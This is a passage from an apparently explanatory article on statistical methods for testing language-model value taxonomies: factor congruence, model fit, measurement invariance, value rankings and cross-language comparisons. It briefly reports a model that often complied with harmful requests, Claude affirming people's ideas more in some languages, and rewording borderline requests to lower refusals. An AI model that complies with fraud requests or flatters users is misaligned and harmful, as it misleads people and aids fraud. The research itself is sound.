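Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between the embeddings of two values' descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Embeddings of example replies that support or oppose each value did substantially better. The best predictions came from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each value, the researchers took the average difference between a model's activations for supporting and opposing replies. The similarity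 between these differences correlated with the training effects at 0.45. No similarity measure could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on caution may affect boldness differently from how training on boldness affects caution.

The figure of 0.05 is a serious problem for anyone who expects headings based on meaning to predict the side effects of training. But it probably understates how well descriptions can predict those effects in general, because Liu and colleagues had already removed duplicate values. Training on one of two near-synonyms would presumably strengthen the other.

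Their ValueMap method groups values by the similarity of these activation differences. It sorted the 266 lower-level values from Huang and colleagues' taxonomy into four clusters: attunement (healthy relationships and emotional growth), rigor, stewardship (the long-term welfare of society and third parties) and integrity. The clusters come from a model's activations, not from measured training effects, so they depend on the link between the two, which is only moderately strong.

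Liu and colleagues tested whether values under the same heading had similar effects when models were trained on them. They scored each set of headings by how many standard deviations it was above random groupings of the same sizes. ValueMap scored 2.61, and LitmusValues, which sorts values into 16 categories based on theories of human values, scored 1.62. The headings of Huang and colleagues scored 0.95, and about one random grouping in six would score at least that high if the scores follow a bell curve. ValueMap also did well on models other than the one that supplied its activations.

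None of the three taxonomies came from factor analysis, so the experiment doesn't show how well co-occurrence predicts training effects. Researchers could score GPLA's five factors in the same way. For the value axes, they could train a model on "positive framing" and see whether it becomes less rigorous. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic made substantially more errors. How a labeller understands the words can't explain factual errors, so this finding is some of the better evidence that Warmth vs. Rigor reflects a real trade-off, at least under training.

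### Ranking values from their trade-offs

Zhang and colleagues supplied data for another test of prediction. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict, such as whether an internet company should charge poorer communities less, and gave them to twelve models. Judges, mostly Claude models, scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

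On the Alignment Forum, a researcher posting as Tim used 43,960 of these requests to rank 3,302 values for each model. The ranking uses the same formula as GPLA's safety classifier, but compares values instead of models and adds a term to account for requests worded to favour one side. Grok-4, for example, has a strength of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", so the formula gives "dramatic craft" a better than 99.9% chance of winning. GPT-4.1-mini's strengths for the two values are only 1.73 apart, which gives a chance of about 85%.

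Tim fitted the rankings on 90% of the data and used them to predict the winners in the rest. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Some models' ordering of values may vary from case to case. There were also only about 27 requests per value. Because the held-out answers came from the same kinds of requests and judges, a consistent quirk of the judges would raise the accuracy.

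In a harder test, an automated auditor held longer conversations with four of the models, including Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 20 pairs of values chosen because the rankings predicted clear preferences. Each model's results matched the predicted preferences more often than chance, though least well for GPT-4.1-mini. Predictions about which of two models would favour a value more were correct for some pairs of models but not others.

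The rankings mostly failed to predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but overall the models refused just as often. The one exception, Grok-4 on requests that Claude had written, could be due to chance. Tim suggests that training may give models something like firm rules about refusals that override their other preferences.

These experiments rank individual values without grouping them, so they support the idea that some models have consistent preferences but don't support any particular taxonomy. Researchers could use the same data to test a taxonomy by replacing the 3,302 strengths with a few factor scores per model and predicting the held-out choices again. If five factors predicted Grok-4's choices nearly as well as the full ranking, and better than five groups based on word meanings, the factors would describe something about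 the model beyond the meanings of the words.

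## Which statistics show that two factor solutions are the same?

If a taxonomy's factors describe models, a second study should find the same factors. Results can be stable across studies in three ways. Level stability means that average scores stay the same. Profile stability means that each model keeps the same ordering of values. Structural stability means that the same descriptors group into the same factors, and only this kind is relevant to a taxonomy.

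The table below shows invented scores for three models tested in January and again in June. Each cell lists accuracy, candour and warmth, in that order.

| Model | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 4, 1 | 7, 6, 1 |
| B | 8, 5, 2 | 8, 5, 2 |
| C | 9, 6, 3 | 9, 4, 3 |

Accuracy, candour and warmth average 8, 5 and 2 in both January and June. Accuracy scores highest and warmth lowest for every model in both months, and the correlation between a model's January and June scores averages 0.96. Yet accuracy and candour correlate at +1 across the models in January and at −1 in June, so a factor that combined them in January no longer holds in June. Conversely, if an update made every model two points warmer, the average for warmth would change but the correlations across models wouldn't.

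Researchers sometimes confuse the two kinds of stability. Ye and colleagues measured GPLA's values with two sets of prompts and reported an average within-model correlation of 0.87. This figure measures profile stability, but they presented it as evidence of a consistent value structure.

### Lining up the factors

A factor analysis returns its factors in no fixed order and may reverse the sign of any of them, so the analyst first has to match the factors of the two solutions. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, drew 1,000 heavily overlapping samples of 4,460 people from one personality survey and extracted five factors from each. In 449 samples, the factors came out in a different order than in the first. Three factors allow 48 combinations of order and sign, and five allow 3,840, but a computer can quickly find the best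 match. Some software, such as an R function that Quantargo documents, only finds the best order and signs and leaves the loadings unchanged.

Matching factors isn't always enough to show that two solutions are the same, because they can describe the same correlations with axes that point in different directions. The unrotated and rotated components did this for "warmth", "encouragement", "rigor" and "accuracy".

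Procrustes rotation removes such differences by turning one solution until it lies as close as possible to the other. The name comes from a robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. If $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are the two tables of loadings, the analyst looks for the rotation $\mathbf{T}$ that minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{A}\mathbf{T} - \mathbf{B} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{T}^{T}\mathbf{T} = \mathbf{I}.$$

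The singular value decomposition $\mathbf{A}^{T}\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^{T}$, where $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are rotations (possibly with reflections) and $\mathbf{S}$ is diagonal, gives $\mathbf{T} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^{T}$ as the rotation that best aligns $\mathbf{A}$ with $\mathbf{B}$. Contreras used this step when comparing solutions from different sets of models, because oblimin can place the axes differently in a new sample even when the underlying five-dimensional space hasn't changed.

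Agreement is worth reporting both before and after Procrustes rotation. If the solutions agree only after rotation, the second study has found the same factor space but different axes, so it doesn't settle whether "warmth", for example, should be a heading in the taxonomy.

### The congruence coefficient

The usual measure of agreement between two matched columns of loadings, $x$ and $y$, is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

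$$\phi = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum x_i^2 \,\sum y_i^2}}.$$

Suppose four descriptors load on a factor at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 in one study and at 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 in another. The products of the paired loadings add up to 0.56 + 0.56 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 1.45. The squared loadings add up to 1.50 in the first study and 1.47 in the second, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 1.485. Tucker's congruence coefficient is therefore 1.45/1.485 = 0.98.

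The coefficient does not depend on the overall size of the loadings. If the second study had found loadings of 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.05, half those of the first, the coefficient would be 1, although the factor would account for only a quarter as much of each descriptor's variance.

The congruence coefficient has a more serious weakness when all the loadings have the same sign. If one factor has loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and another has 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, the descriptors that load most strongly on one factor load least strongly on the other, and the Pearson correlation between the columns is −1. But the products of the paired loadings add up to 1.28 and the squares in each column add up to 1.60, so the congruence coefficient is 1.28/1.60 = 0.80.

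This happens because the coefficient measures loadings from zero, whereas Pearson's correlation measures them from their average. Lovik and colleagues cite an example with only positive loadings in which no reordering of the descriptors could bring the coefficient below 0.67. If two long columns contain unrelated loadings spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, the coefficient will be about 0.92. Broad factors on which nearly every value loads positively, such as a "good assistant" factor, will therefore seem to replicate even if the values that load most strongly on them change completely.

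Pearson's correlation can be strongly negative even when two sets of loadings are practically the same. Loadings of 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.79 correlate at −0.98 with loadings of 0.79, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.80, because the calculation subtracts each set's average and leaves only trivial differences. Pearson's correlation also depends on which other descriptors the analyst includes. Adding four descriptors with zero loadings in both studies to the example with opposite patterns raises Pearson's correlation from −1 to 0.64, while congruence stays at 0.80. The analyst should calculate both over the full list of values and look closely at any factor for which they disagree.

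Lovik and colleagues propose a modified coefficient that uses the absolute value of each product. In their survey, it produced one wrong match between factors, compared with 99 for the ordinary coefficient. But it is unsuitable for judging whether two value factors mean the same thing. Suppose "change" and "stability" load at 0.7 and −0.7 in one study and both load at 0.7 in another. The ordinary coefficient is 0, but the modified one is 1, even though the two values have opposite signs in the first factor and the same sign in the second.

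### Cut-offs and chance agreement

The usual cut-offs come from a 2006 study by Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge, who compared the congruence coefficient with factor analysis practitioners' judgments of how similar factors looked. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values above 0.95 indicate that the two factors can be treated as equal. These cut-offs summarise expert opinion, and the experts didn't fully agree. According to *semanticfa*, personality researchers judged factors with low congruence to be more different than intelligence researchers did.

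Two factors can be the same even when their coefficient is low. Lovik and colleagues found correctly matched factors with coefficients as low as 0.47, even though their samples overlapped heavily. Low coefficients between matching factors are more likely when samples are small. Suppose 5 of the 20 values on a list load at 0.7 on a factor, and sampling error shifts each loading independently by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Two studies of the same population would then have a coefficient of roughly 0.79 with 30 models each and 0.96 with 200 each. The smaller studies would fail the 0.95 cut-off even though the true factor was the same.

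A mean congruence can also hide factors that match poorly. *semanticfa* compared five factors derived from the wording of a personality questionnaire with five derived from people's answers. The mean congruence was 0.744, but three factors matched more closely and two only weakly. A taxonomy therefore needs a separate congruence value for each heading.

Procrustes rotation creates the opposite problem, because it rotates one solution to match the other as closely as possible and so produces some agreement even between random loadings. With five factors of random loadings centred on zero, the average congruence after rotation is roughly 0.4 for 20 values but below 0.2 for 123. With four factors and ten values, it is about 0.55. Congruence therefore needs much more cautious interpretation in a study that uses only Schwartz's ten values than in one that uses GPLA's full list.

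A permutation baseline shows how much agreement to expect by chance:

1. Shuffle the value names attached to the rows of one loading table.
2. Repeat the matching and Procrustes rotation exactly as in the real comparison.
3. Record the congruence of each factor.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and check whether the real coefficients exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

The baseline also corrects for loadings that share a sign. In the example with opposite patterns, shuffling gives an average congruence of 0.90, and the observed 0.80 is the lowest value any order can produce. The 0.98 in the worked example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the 24 possible orders of its four loadings give a coefficient at least that high, so a random order would do so 8% of the time.

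The analyst can put the result on a scale where chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, as the adjusted Rand index does for clusters:

$$\phi_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\phi - \phi_0}{1 - \phi_0},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average from the shuffles. The two examples then score 0.84 and −1. If the list contains near-synonyms, the analyst should shuffle them as a block. Shuffling them separately breaks up words that would stay together in any real study, which makes chance agreement look lower than it is.

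### Choosing what to change

A coefficient only shows whether factors stay the same despite the particular differences between the two data sets. This table lists the designs roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of rows | single replies or runs | models, prompts, labeller, word list |
| Bootstrap of whole models | the mix of models | prompts, labeller, word list |
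| Leaving out a model family | one developer's models | prompts, labeller, word list |
| New prompts | the situations models respond to | models, labeller, word list |
| New labeller | who scores the texts | models, texts, word list |
| Full repeat | everything from elicitation on | the general method |

A random split of rows is a weak test of replication when each model supplies many rows, because both halves contain the same models. In a sample of 33 models, two unrelated values will correlate beyond ±0.34 about one time in 20. This chance correlation will appear in both halves, so a factor built on it will seem to replicate.

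Resampling rows within a single model has the same limitation. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used bootstrapped exploratory graph analysis to check how reliably each item in a personality questionnaire returned to its group. The item about valuing artistic experiences returned to its group in 100% of samples for all four models, even though it was grouped with "is original, comes up with new ideas" in three models and in a separate group from that item in gpt-oss-120b.

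In a bootstrap of whole models, the analyst draws models at random with replacement and includes every row from each model drawn. A bootstrap sample from 33 models contains about 21 different ones. The spread of the coefficients across samples shows how much a factor depends on the mix of models. But every sample comes from the original 33, so comparing its solution with the full solution still overstates how well the factor would hold in new models.

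A factor can depend on a group of related models, so Contreras refitted the factors after leaving out each developer's models in turn. This can reveal that one developer's models were responsible for a factor. It is a weak test for developers with only one model, since nearly all the data stay in place. A stricter test splits the models into two random halves, keeping each developer's models together, fits a separate solution to each half, and repeats the split many times.

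New prompts test whether the factors depend on the questions, which no selection of models can test. The new prompts should cover different situations rather than reword the old prompts. When testing a new labeller, the analyst should start with the same texts, so that any change in the loadings comes from the scoring. After testing each change separately, the analyst can change the prompts, labeller and models together to better judge how well the factors would replicate in someone else's study.

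If researchers repeat the whole study with a new word list, the two studies may share few descriptors, and the congruence coefficient requires the same descriptors in both. Using only the shared words would bias the comparison towards agreement, since they are probably the most common ones. A better method is to score a new set of texts on both lists, calculate the factor scores under each taxonomy, and correlate them. If the scores for a "care" factor from one list and a "warmth" factor from the other correlate at 0.9, the two factors rank the texts in nearly the same order despite their different words.

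### Confirmatory factor analysis on held-out data

Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states in advance which values belong to which factor, estimates those loadings and fixes the others at zero. The model predicts every correlation between values, and the analyst compares these predictions with the correlations in data that were not used to build the taxonomy. Testing the model on the original data would make it seem to fit better than it does, because the taxonomy partly reflects chance patterns in that data.

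The statistic $\chi^2$ measures the gap between predicted and observed correlations. If the model is exactly right and the sample is large, it will be close to the degrees of freedom, $df$, which count how many separate ways the model could have failed. Two common indices start from the excess over that number. For $N$ independent rows, the root mean square error of approximation is

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\,0)}{df\,(N-1)}},$$

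and lower is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the excess with that of a baseline model in which no values correlate:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\,0)}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}.$$

This formula applies when the baseline fits worse than the model, as it almost always does. A CFI of 1 is a perfect score. The usual cut-offs are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, though many researchers accept 0.90 and 0.08.

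Suppose 16 values belong to four factors and the held-out data have 500 independent rows. If the model has a $\chi^2$ of 294 on 98 degrees of freedom, the RMSEA is 0.06. If the baseline has a $\chi^2$ of 2,100 on 120 degrees of freedom, the CFI is 0.90. If the values correlate more weakly and the baseline $\chi^2$ is only 900, the CFI drops to 0.75 but the RMSEA stays the same. The two indices can therefore rank taxonomies differently. For GPLA's data, Ye and colleagues' five factors had a higher CFI than Schwartz's four broad values (0.68 against 0.56) but a worse RMSEA (0.12 against 0.10).

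Long lists of items lower the CFI. Contreras got a CFI of 0.528 with 100 questionnaire items, 0.813 with the best six items for each factor and 0.864 with the best four, while the RMSEA stayed between 0.076 and 0.079. The claim about the factors was the same each time. An analyst could therefore reach the CFI cut-off by keeping only a few near-synonyms for each factor.

Dependence between rows raises the RMSEA. For unrelated values, it multiplies $\chi^2$ by about $1 + (m-1)\rho^2$, where $m$ is the number of rows per language model and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of each score's variance that lies between language models. The correlation is squared because each covariance involves two scores. Half of GPLA's 693 rows is about 346, or about ten from each of 33 language models. If half of each score's variance lies between language models, $\chi^2$ is about 3.4 times as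 large as it would be with independent rows, and a perfectly correct factor model would have an RMSEA of about 0.08 instead of zero.

Personality researchers have argued for decades about what poor fit means. Herrmann and Pfister describe the results of confirmatory tests of personality questionnaires as largely discouraging, with many traits linked to more than one factor. *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (1996) reports a study of 229 adults who answered a standard questionnaire for five broad traits. The fit was not high, although the answers roughly followed the expected five factors. The paper recommended rotation towards a target instead, which clearly recovered the factors in Chinese and Japanese versions of the questionnaire. Schimmack objects on his Replication Index blog that the theory needs "a method that can falsify bad models".

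Congruence and model fit test different claims. High congruence shows that a factor pattern recurs, even if the factors leave many correlations unexplained, while good fit shows that the stated factors account for nearly all the correlations in one data set. Congruence with a proper baseline can support a claim that a taxonomy's headings recur, but a claim that five factors are sufficient needs a test of fit.

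Exploratory structural equation modelling is a compromise that lets values load on several factors. In Contreras's analysis of 100 items, it raised the CFI from 0.528 to 0.646. The differences between predicted and observed correlations are often more useful than either index. If a few large differences all involve "responsibility" and "responsible guidance", the list needs near-duplicates removed. If every value for warmth correlates with every value for humour more than the model predicts, the taxonomy may lack a factor.

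### When scores are comparable

Even if two groups of models share the same factors, their scores may not be comparable. Measurement invariance concerns how scores relate to factors in each group. For value $j$ in group $g$, the model is

$$x_{jg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\theta + \epsilon_{jg},$$

where $\theta$ is the position on the factor, $\lambda$ the loading, $\tau$ the intercept (the score expected when $\theta$ is zero) and $\epsilon$ the remainder. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the one above it.

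| Level | What must be equal in all groups | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which values belong to which factor | the headings |
| Metric | the loadings as well | how factors relate to one another and to other measures |
| Scalar | the intercepts as well | average factor scores |
| Strict | the variances of the remainders as well | the spread and reliability of raw totals |

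The course notes *Multiple group CFA* point out that no comparison is safe if even the configural level fails. Metric invariance is stricter than congruence, because two groups' loadings can have a congruence of 1 even when one group's loadings are half the other's.

Scalar invariance matters most for ranking models or languages. Suppose a warmth score is the average of three values with equal loadings, one of which is "respect". If a language's grammar requires polite verb forms, a labeller might score "respect" 0.3 points higher in that language at the same level of warmth. The average would then be 0.1 points higher, even though the model is no warmer. The loadings would be the same across languages and only the intercept for "respect" would differ, so neither congruence nor a test of metric invariance would detect the problem. When labels only record whether a value is present, the threshold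 for marking it takes the place of the intercept.

To test invariance, the analyst fits the levels from least to most strict and checks how much the fit worsens at each step. By a common rule, a drop of more than 0.01 in the CFI is evidence against the stricter level. If only a few values cause the drop, the analyst can let their loadings or intercepts differ and keep the others equal.

Relaxing constraints one by one works poorly with many groups. Cheung (2025) warns that when several constraints look equally bad, the order in which the analyst relaxes them can change which values appear to cause the misfit, and that a long series of changes can easily produce a wrong model. The alignment method avoids this series. It starts from the configural model and chooses the factor means and variances that make loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups, without changing the fit.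 It would therefore be better suited to comparing 20 languages.

With hundreds of thousands of conversations, tests will also detect differences too small to matter. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, therefore emphasise measures of the size of the bias in each item. For a value taxonomy, the practical measure is how far a model's factor score would move if the analyst removed the biased value.

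### What can one do with 30 models?

Contreras cites two usual minimums for human questionnaires: 100 respondents, or five per item. Five per item would require 1,200 models for Contreras's 240 items and 615 for GPLA's 123 values, and repeated rows from the same model don't count as new respondents. Comparing the structure in two groups of models, such as open and closed ones, would take at least 100 models per group, and preferably 200. Psychologists reach such numbers easily. For example, a tutorial by Stellenbosch University (2025) compares personality factors in 919 men and 1,881 women.

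With 30 models and 30 or more values, standard confirmatory factor analysis of the models' averages can't run because the correlation matrix has no inverse. The analyst can instead merge the values into eight to twelve composites, state in advance which ones belong together, and check whether composites under the same heading correlate more strongly than composites under different headings. Shuffling the composites among the headings gives a baseline for comparison. This tests the grouping without estimating dozens of loadings, but it will detect only large differences.

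Simulation can show whether sampling error alone could explain a low congruence coefficient. The analyst generates many artificial samples of 30 models from the published loadings, refits the factors to each sample, and records their congruence with the published solution. If the simulated coefficients mostly fall between 0.75 and 0.95, a coefficient of 0.80 in a real study is no reason to think the factor has changed, but 0.40 would be strong evidence that it has.

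If each of the 30 models has thousands of labelled conversations, the analyst can treat the conversations as rows and the models as groups, fit a separate factor solution to each model, and compare all 435 pairs. Invariance tests also become feasible. The results would show whether, for example, warmth and rigor are negatively correlated across conversations within every model. They wouldn't show whether warmer models are less rigorous than others, because there are still only 30 observations for that comparison.

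## Do the factors hold across models, prompts and languages?

ValueLex is the only one of the four taxonomies that has separate structures for two kinds of model. Biedma and colleagues found three headings in their main sample and four in pretrained models, but the pretrained models were continuing text rather than answering questions. The published tests of GPLA and the value axes mostly cover model fit and average scores. Questionnaire studies have compared factor structures more directly, but usually with scales for personality or work rather than values.

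### GPLA on held-out data

Ye and colleagues built GPLA's five factors from half of their data and reserved the other half for a confirmatory factor analysis. For comparison, they fitted Schwartz's four broad values and his ten narrower ones to all the data.

| System | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| GPLA, five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Schwartz, four broad values | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |
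| Lenient cut-off | at least 0.90 | at most 0.08 |

GPLA has the best CFI and the worst RMSEA. All three systems miss even the lenient cut-offs on both measures, so none of them accounts well for the correlations among the values.

The comparison is also uneven because GPLA's groups come from correlations in these data, whereas an embedding model assigned each value to the Schwartz group closest to it in meaning. The model had to put "Logic" in one of these groups, although none of Schwartz's values is about reasoning. The poor fit of his groups may partly reflect bad assignments rather than a fault in his theory.

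Two other published figures suggest that the systems didn't even cover the same values. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) both combine a measure of fit with a penalty for the number of estimated parameters, $k$. The penalty is $2k$ for AIC and $k \ln N$ for BIC, where $N$ is the number of rows, so

$$\text{BIC} - \text{AIC} = k(\ln N - 2).$$

A model that ties each of $p$ values to one of $f$ correlated factors has $k = 2p + f(f-1)/2$ parameters, and its BIC exceeds its AIC by $k(\ln n - 2)$, where $n$ is the number of rows. The published difference is 1,144 for Schwartz's four groups and 880 for GPLA. With 693 rows, 123 values would give the first figure and 92 values would give the second to within rounding. If these counts are right, Schwartz's groups had to cover 31 values that GPLA's published factors leave out. Ye and colleagues had removed values partly to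 get clearer loadings. GPLA also has the lower AIC and BIC, but these criteria can only rank models of the same data.

GPLA's figure of 693 rows is odd, because half of the data is only about 346 rows. Ye and colleagues used resampling to enlarge the half that produced the factors, and they may have done the same with the held-out half. If so, the repeated rows would make GPLA's RMSEA look worse than it should, since even a correct model would score about 0.05. Alternatively, the test may have included the rows that produced the factors.

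Ye and colleagues don't say how they divided the data. A random split of the rows would almost certainly put all 33 models and all 21 prompts in both halves, so it would test new pairings of the same models and prompts, not new models. They could run a harder test by building the factors without one model family, such as Qwen1.5 or GPT, and then fitting them to that family.

### Ordinary dilemmas and harmful requests

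Ye and colleagues also compared GPLA scores from two sets of prompts, one from their earlier work on measuring values and one from SALAD-Bench, which contains prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They correlated the two sets of scores for each of 17 models. The average correlation was 0.87 and the median was 0.945.

Even as a measure of profile stability, these correlations need a baseline. If nearly every model scores high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking, one model's scores on the first set will correlate strongly with another model's scores on the second. Ye and colleagues could calculate the average correlation between different models from their existing data. If it were 0.80, most of the 0.87 would come from what the models have in common.

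Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 had a correlation of only 0.19, much lower than the other models, while its successor, v0.2, had 0.98. This is probably because v0.1 often complied with harmful requests. Its safety score was 54, compared with 80 for v0.2. A model that refuses to write a phishing email sounds responsible under both sets of prompts, but one that writes the email may sound responsible when it gives career advice and reckless when it helps a fraudster. If this is the reason, the low correlation reflects a real change in what the model expresses.

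Ye and colleagues report that more consistent models tend to be safer, with a correlation of 0.73. This result depends on three models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, which are the least consistent and the least safe. Among the other 14, the correlation is about −0.03.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, also found a stable profile. The study put 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet, both as direct questions and as requests for advice. Removing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) did not change the values Claude expressed, and the smaller Claude Haiku had the same profile. But this too shows only that the profile is stable. To test whether GPLA's structure holds across prompts, Ye and colleagues would need to score all their respondents on both sets, run a separate factor analysis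 on each, and compare the loadings.

### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic compared Claude's average position on the four value axes across 20 languages. These are the languages it names at the ends of each axis.

| Axis | Furthest towards the first end | Furthest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
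| Depth vs. Brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on Warmth vs. Rigor and on Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor and more often affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that one person shows Claude in Hindi and another in Russian. The Hindi speaker might end up thinking better of the plan than the Russian speaker does, or the reverse, simply because Claude's feedback differs between the languages.

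Anthropic's article says the researchers ran a single reduction on the pooled conversations, then averaged the positions for each language. Comparing these averages assumes that the same values go together in all 20 languages. The pooled data can't confirm this, because each language supplies only a twentieth of the conversations. Suppose warmth and rigor correlate at −0.20 in 19 languages and at +0.20 in one. The pooled correlation would still be about −0.18, so the axis would look much the same. But in that one language, warm replies would tend to be rigorous too, and a position near the middle could mean plenty of both or little of either.

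Comparing averages also requires scalar invariance or its equivalent for ordered categories. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats differences between groups as uninterpretable without it. Politeness is a concern because Anthropic lists it among the signs of warmth in Hindi and Arabic. The Decoder reports that, despite the tests on translated conversations, Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias between languages.

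Requiring exact equality would be too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, notes that some researchers consider strict invariance excessive, and that the human survey it discusses fails scalar invariance across populations. A simpler check is to leave out every value that depends on polite wording. If Hindi still stayed near the warm end, it would be hard to attribute the shift to grammar.

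Unlike most studies of language models, this one has enough data to test whether its factors hold in each language and model. With about 15,500 conversations per language and 339 values, the largest eigenvalue from pure noise would be about 1.3. The eigenvalues of the four pooled axes average almost 13, if the columns were standardised. Axes of that size would easily show up in a separate analysis of any one language. The researchers could fit the factors separately in all 20 languages and compare them across the 190 pairs, then do the same for the three models.

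### When models fill in questionnaires

Most direct tests of factor structure have used questionnaires written for people. Contreras cites Dorner and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2025) as finding that models' answers to Big Five personality tests don't fall into the five expected groups, even when Cronbach's alpha is high. *A validity-guided workflow* cites Peereboom and colleagues (2025), who found that the factors in models' answers can reflect the direction in which the questions are scored.

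Many questionnaires include reversed statements, so someone who agrees with "I enjoy meeting new people" should tend to disagree with "I avoid parties". *GYROval* reports a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and compared their answers with those of two large human samples. Scores on forward and reversed statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models, which means that models that agreed more with the forward statements also tended to agree more with the reversed ones.

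Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers to response bias, compared with 9% to 16% in people. These percentages follow almost exactly from the correlations. Suppose a score is the sum of a trait, which changes sign for reversed statements, and an independent tendency to agree, which doesn't. If the tendency to agree accounts for a share $b$ of the variance, the correlation between forward and reversed scores is

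$$r = b - (1-b), \quad\text{so}\quad b = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

A correlation of 0.61 gives a share of 81%, and −0.82 gives 9%. The percentages therefore express the same result as the correlations and provide no further evidence for it.

Alpha can't detect this problem. In Meyer and colleagues' data, alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires with only forward statements, but fell towards zero or became negative on balanced ones. A factor from a one-sided questionnaire could be highly reliable and still measure little except a tendency to agree.

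GPLA's respondents don't rate statements, but its evaluator could still give some respondents high scores on every value. The Risk-Taking factor is fairly well protected from this bias because "stability", "conformity", "safety", "comfort" and "tradition" load on it negatively. Social Responsibility lacks this protection because all 43 of its values load positively.

High congruence can mislead in a similar way. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer work questionnaires as those employees. For 10 of the models, congruence with the human factors on a 17-item work engagement scale was no better than a baseline made by shuffling the items. However, the models were imitating employees, so the result is only weak evidence about their own values.

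Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also had models answer in both Lithuanian and English. Answers to the same item differed by 0.26 points on average between the two languages and correlated at 0.89. Individual answers were fairly stable under translation, but small shifts shared by related items could still change the factors.

### A questionnaire about chatbots

The failures might occur only because the questionnaires ask about human lives. Contreras's statements about chatbot behaviour avoid that problem. Each of the 25 models answered them 30 times, and the five factors from the first 15 runs matched those from the other 15 with congruence coefficients of at least 0.957. However, both halves contained the same models, so the match mainly shows that each model answered consistently across runs.

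Leaving out each of the 17 developers in turn was a more demanding test. At least 90% of the statements stayed on their original factor each time, and the median congruence of the worst-matching factor was 0.981. The main exception was Verbosity, whose congruence fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. That factor seems to depend heavily on how OpenAI's models describe themselves relative to the others.

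This is some of the best evidence that a factor structure can hold when the mix of models changes. But the structure comes from the models' descriptions of themselves, and the factor scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the same models' replies (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation for Guardedness was −0.14, even though the human raters agreed with one another more about Guardedness than about any other factor. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity, the least stable factor, had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.40, but with so few models even that could be chance.

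The format of the questions also mattered. Contreras wrote 20 direct statements and five short scenarios for each of 12 topics. The models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07. The scenario scores were probably noisier because there were fewer scenarios, but two good measures of the same disposition should still agree better than that.

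### Human-like values under some prompts

Rozen and colleagues come closest to testing value structure across both models and prompts. In many combinations of model and prompt, the models ranked Schwartz's values much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8. Benevolence tended to rank near the top and dominance near the bottom. But the structure, meaning how the values correlated with one another, depended heavily on the prompt.

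With value anchors, all six models produced a structure close to the human structure, so the six must also have been fairly close to one another. Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 never changed the distance from the human structure by more than 0.02. The same temperature change raised Gemini Pro's distance from 0.42 to 0.75 with demographic prompts, and Gemma 2 9B's from 0.42 to 0.82 with plain instructions.

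No other kind of prompt worked in every model. But the anchors help create the circle, so its stability shows only that the models have similar knowledge of how human values fit together, not that their unprompted values have the same structure.

### A faulty instrument or values that change?

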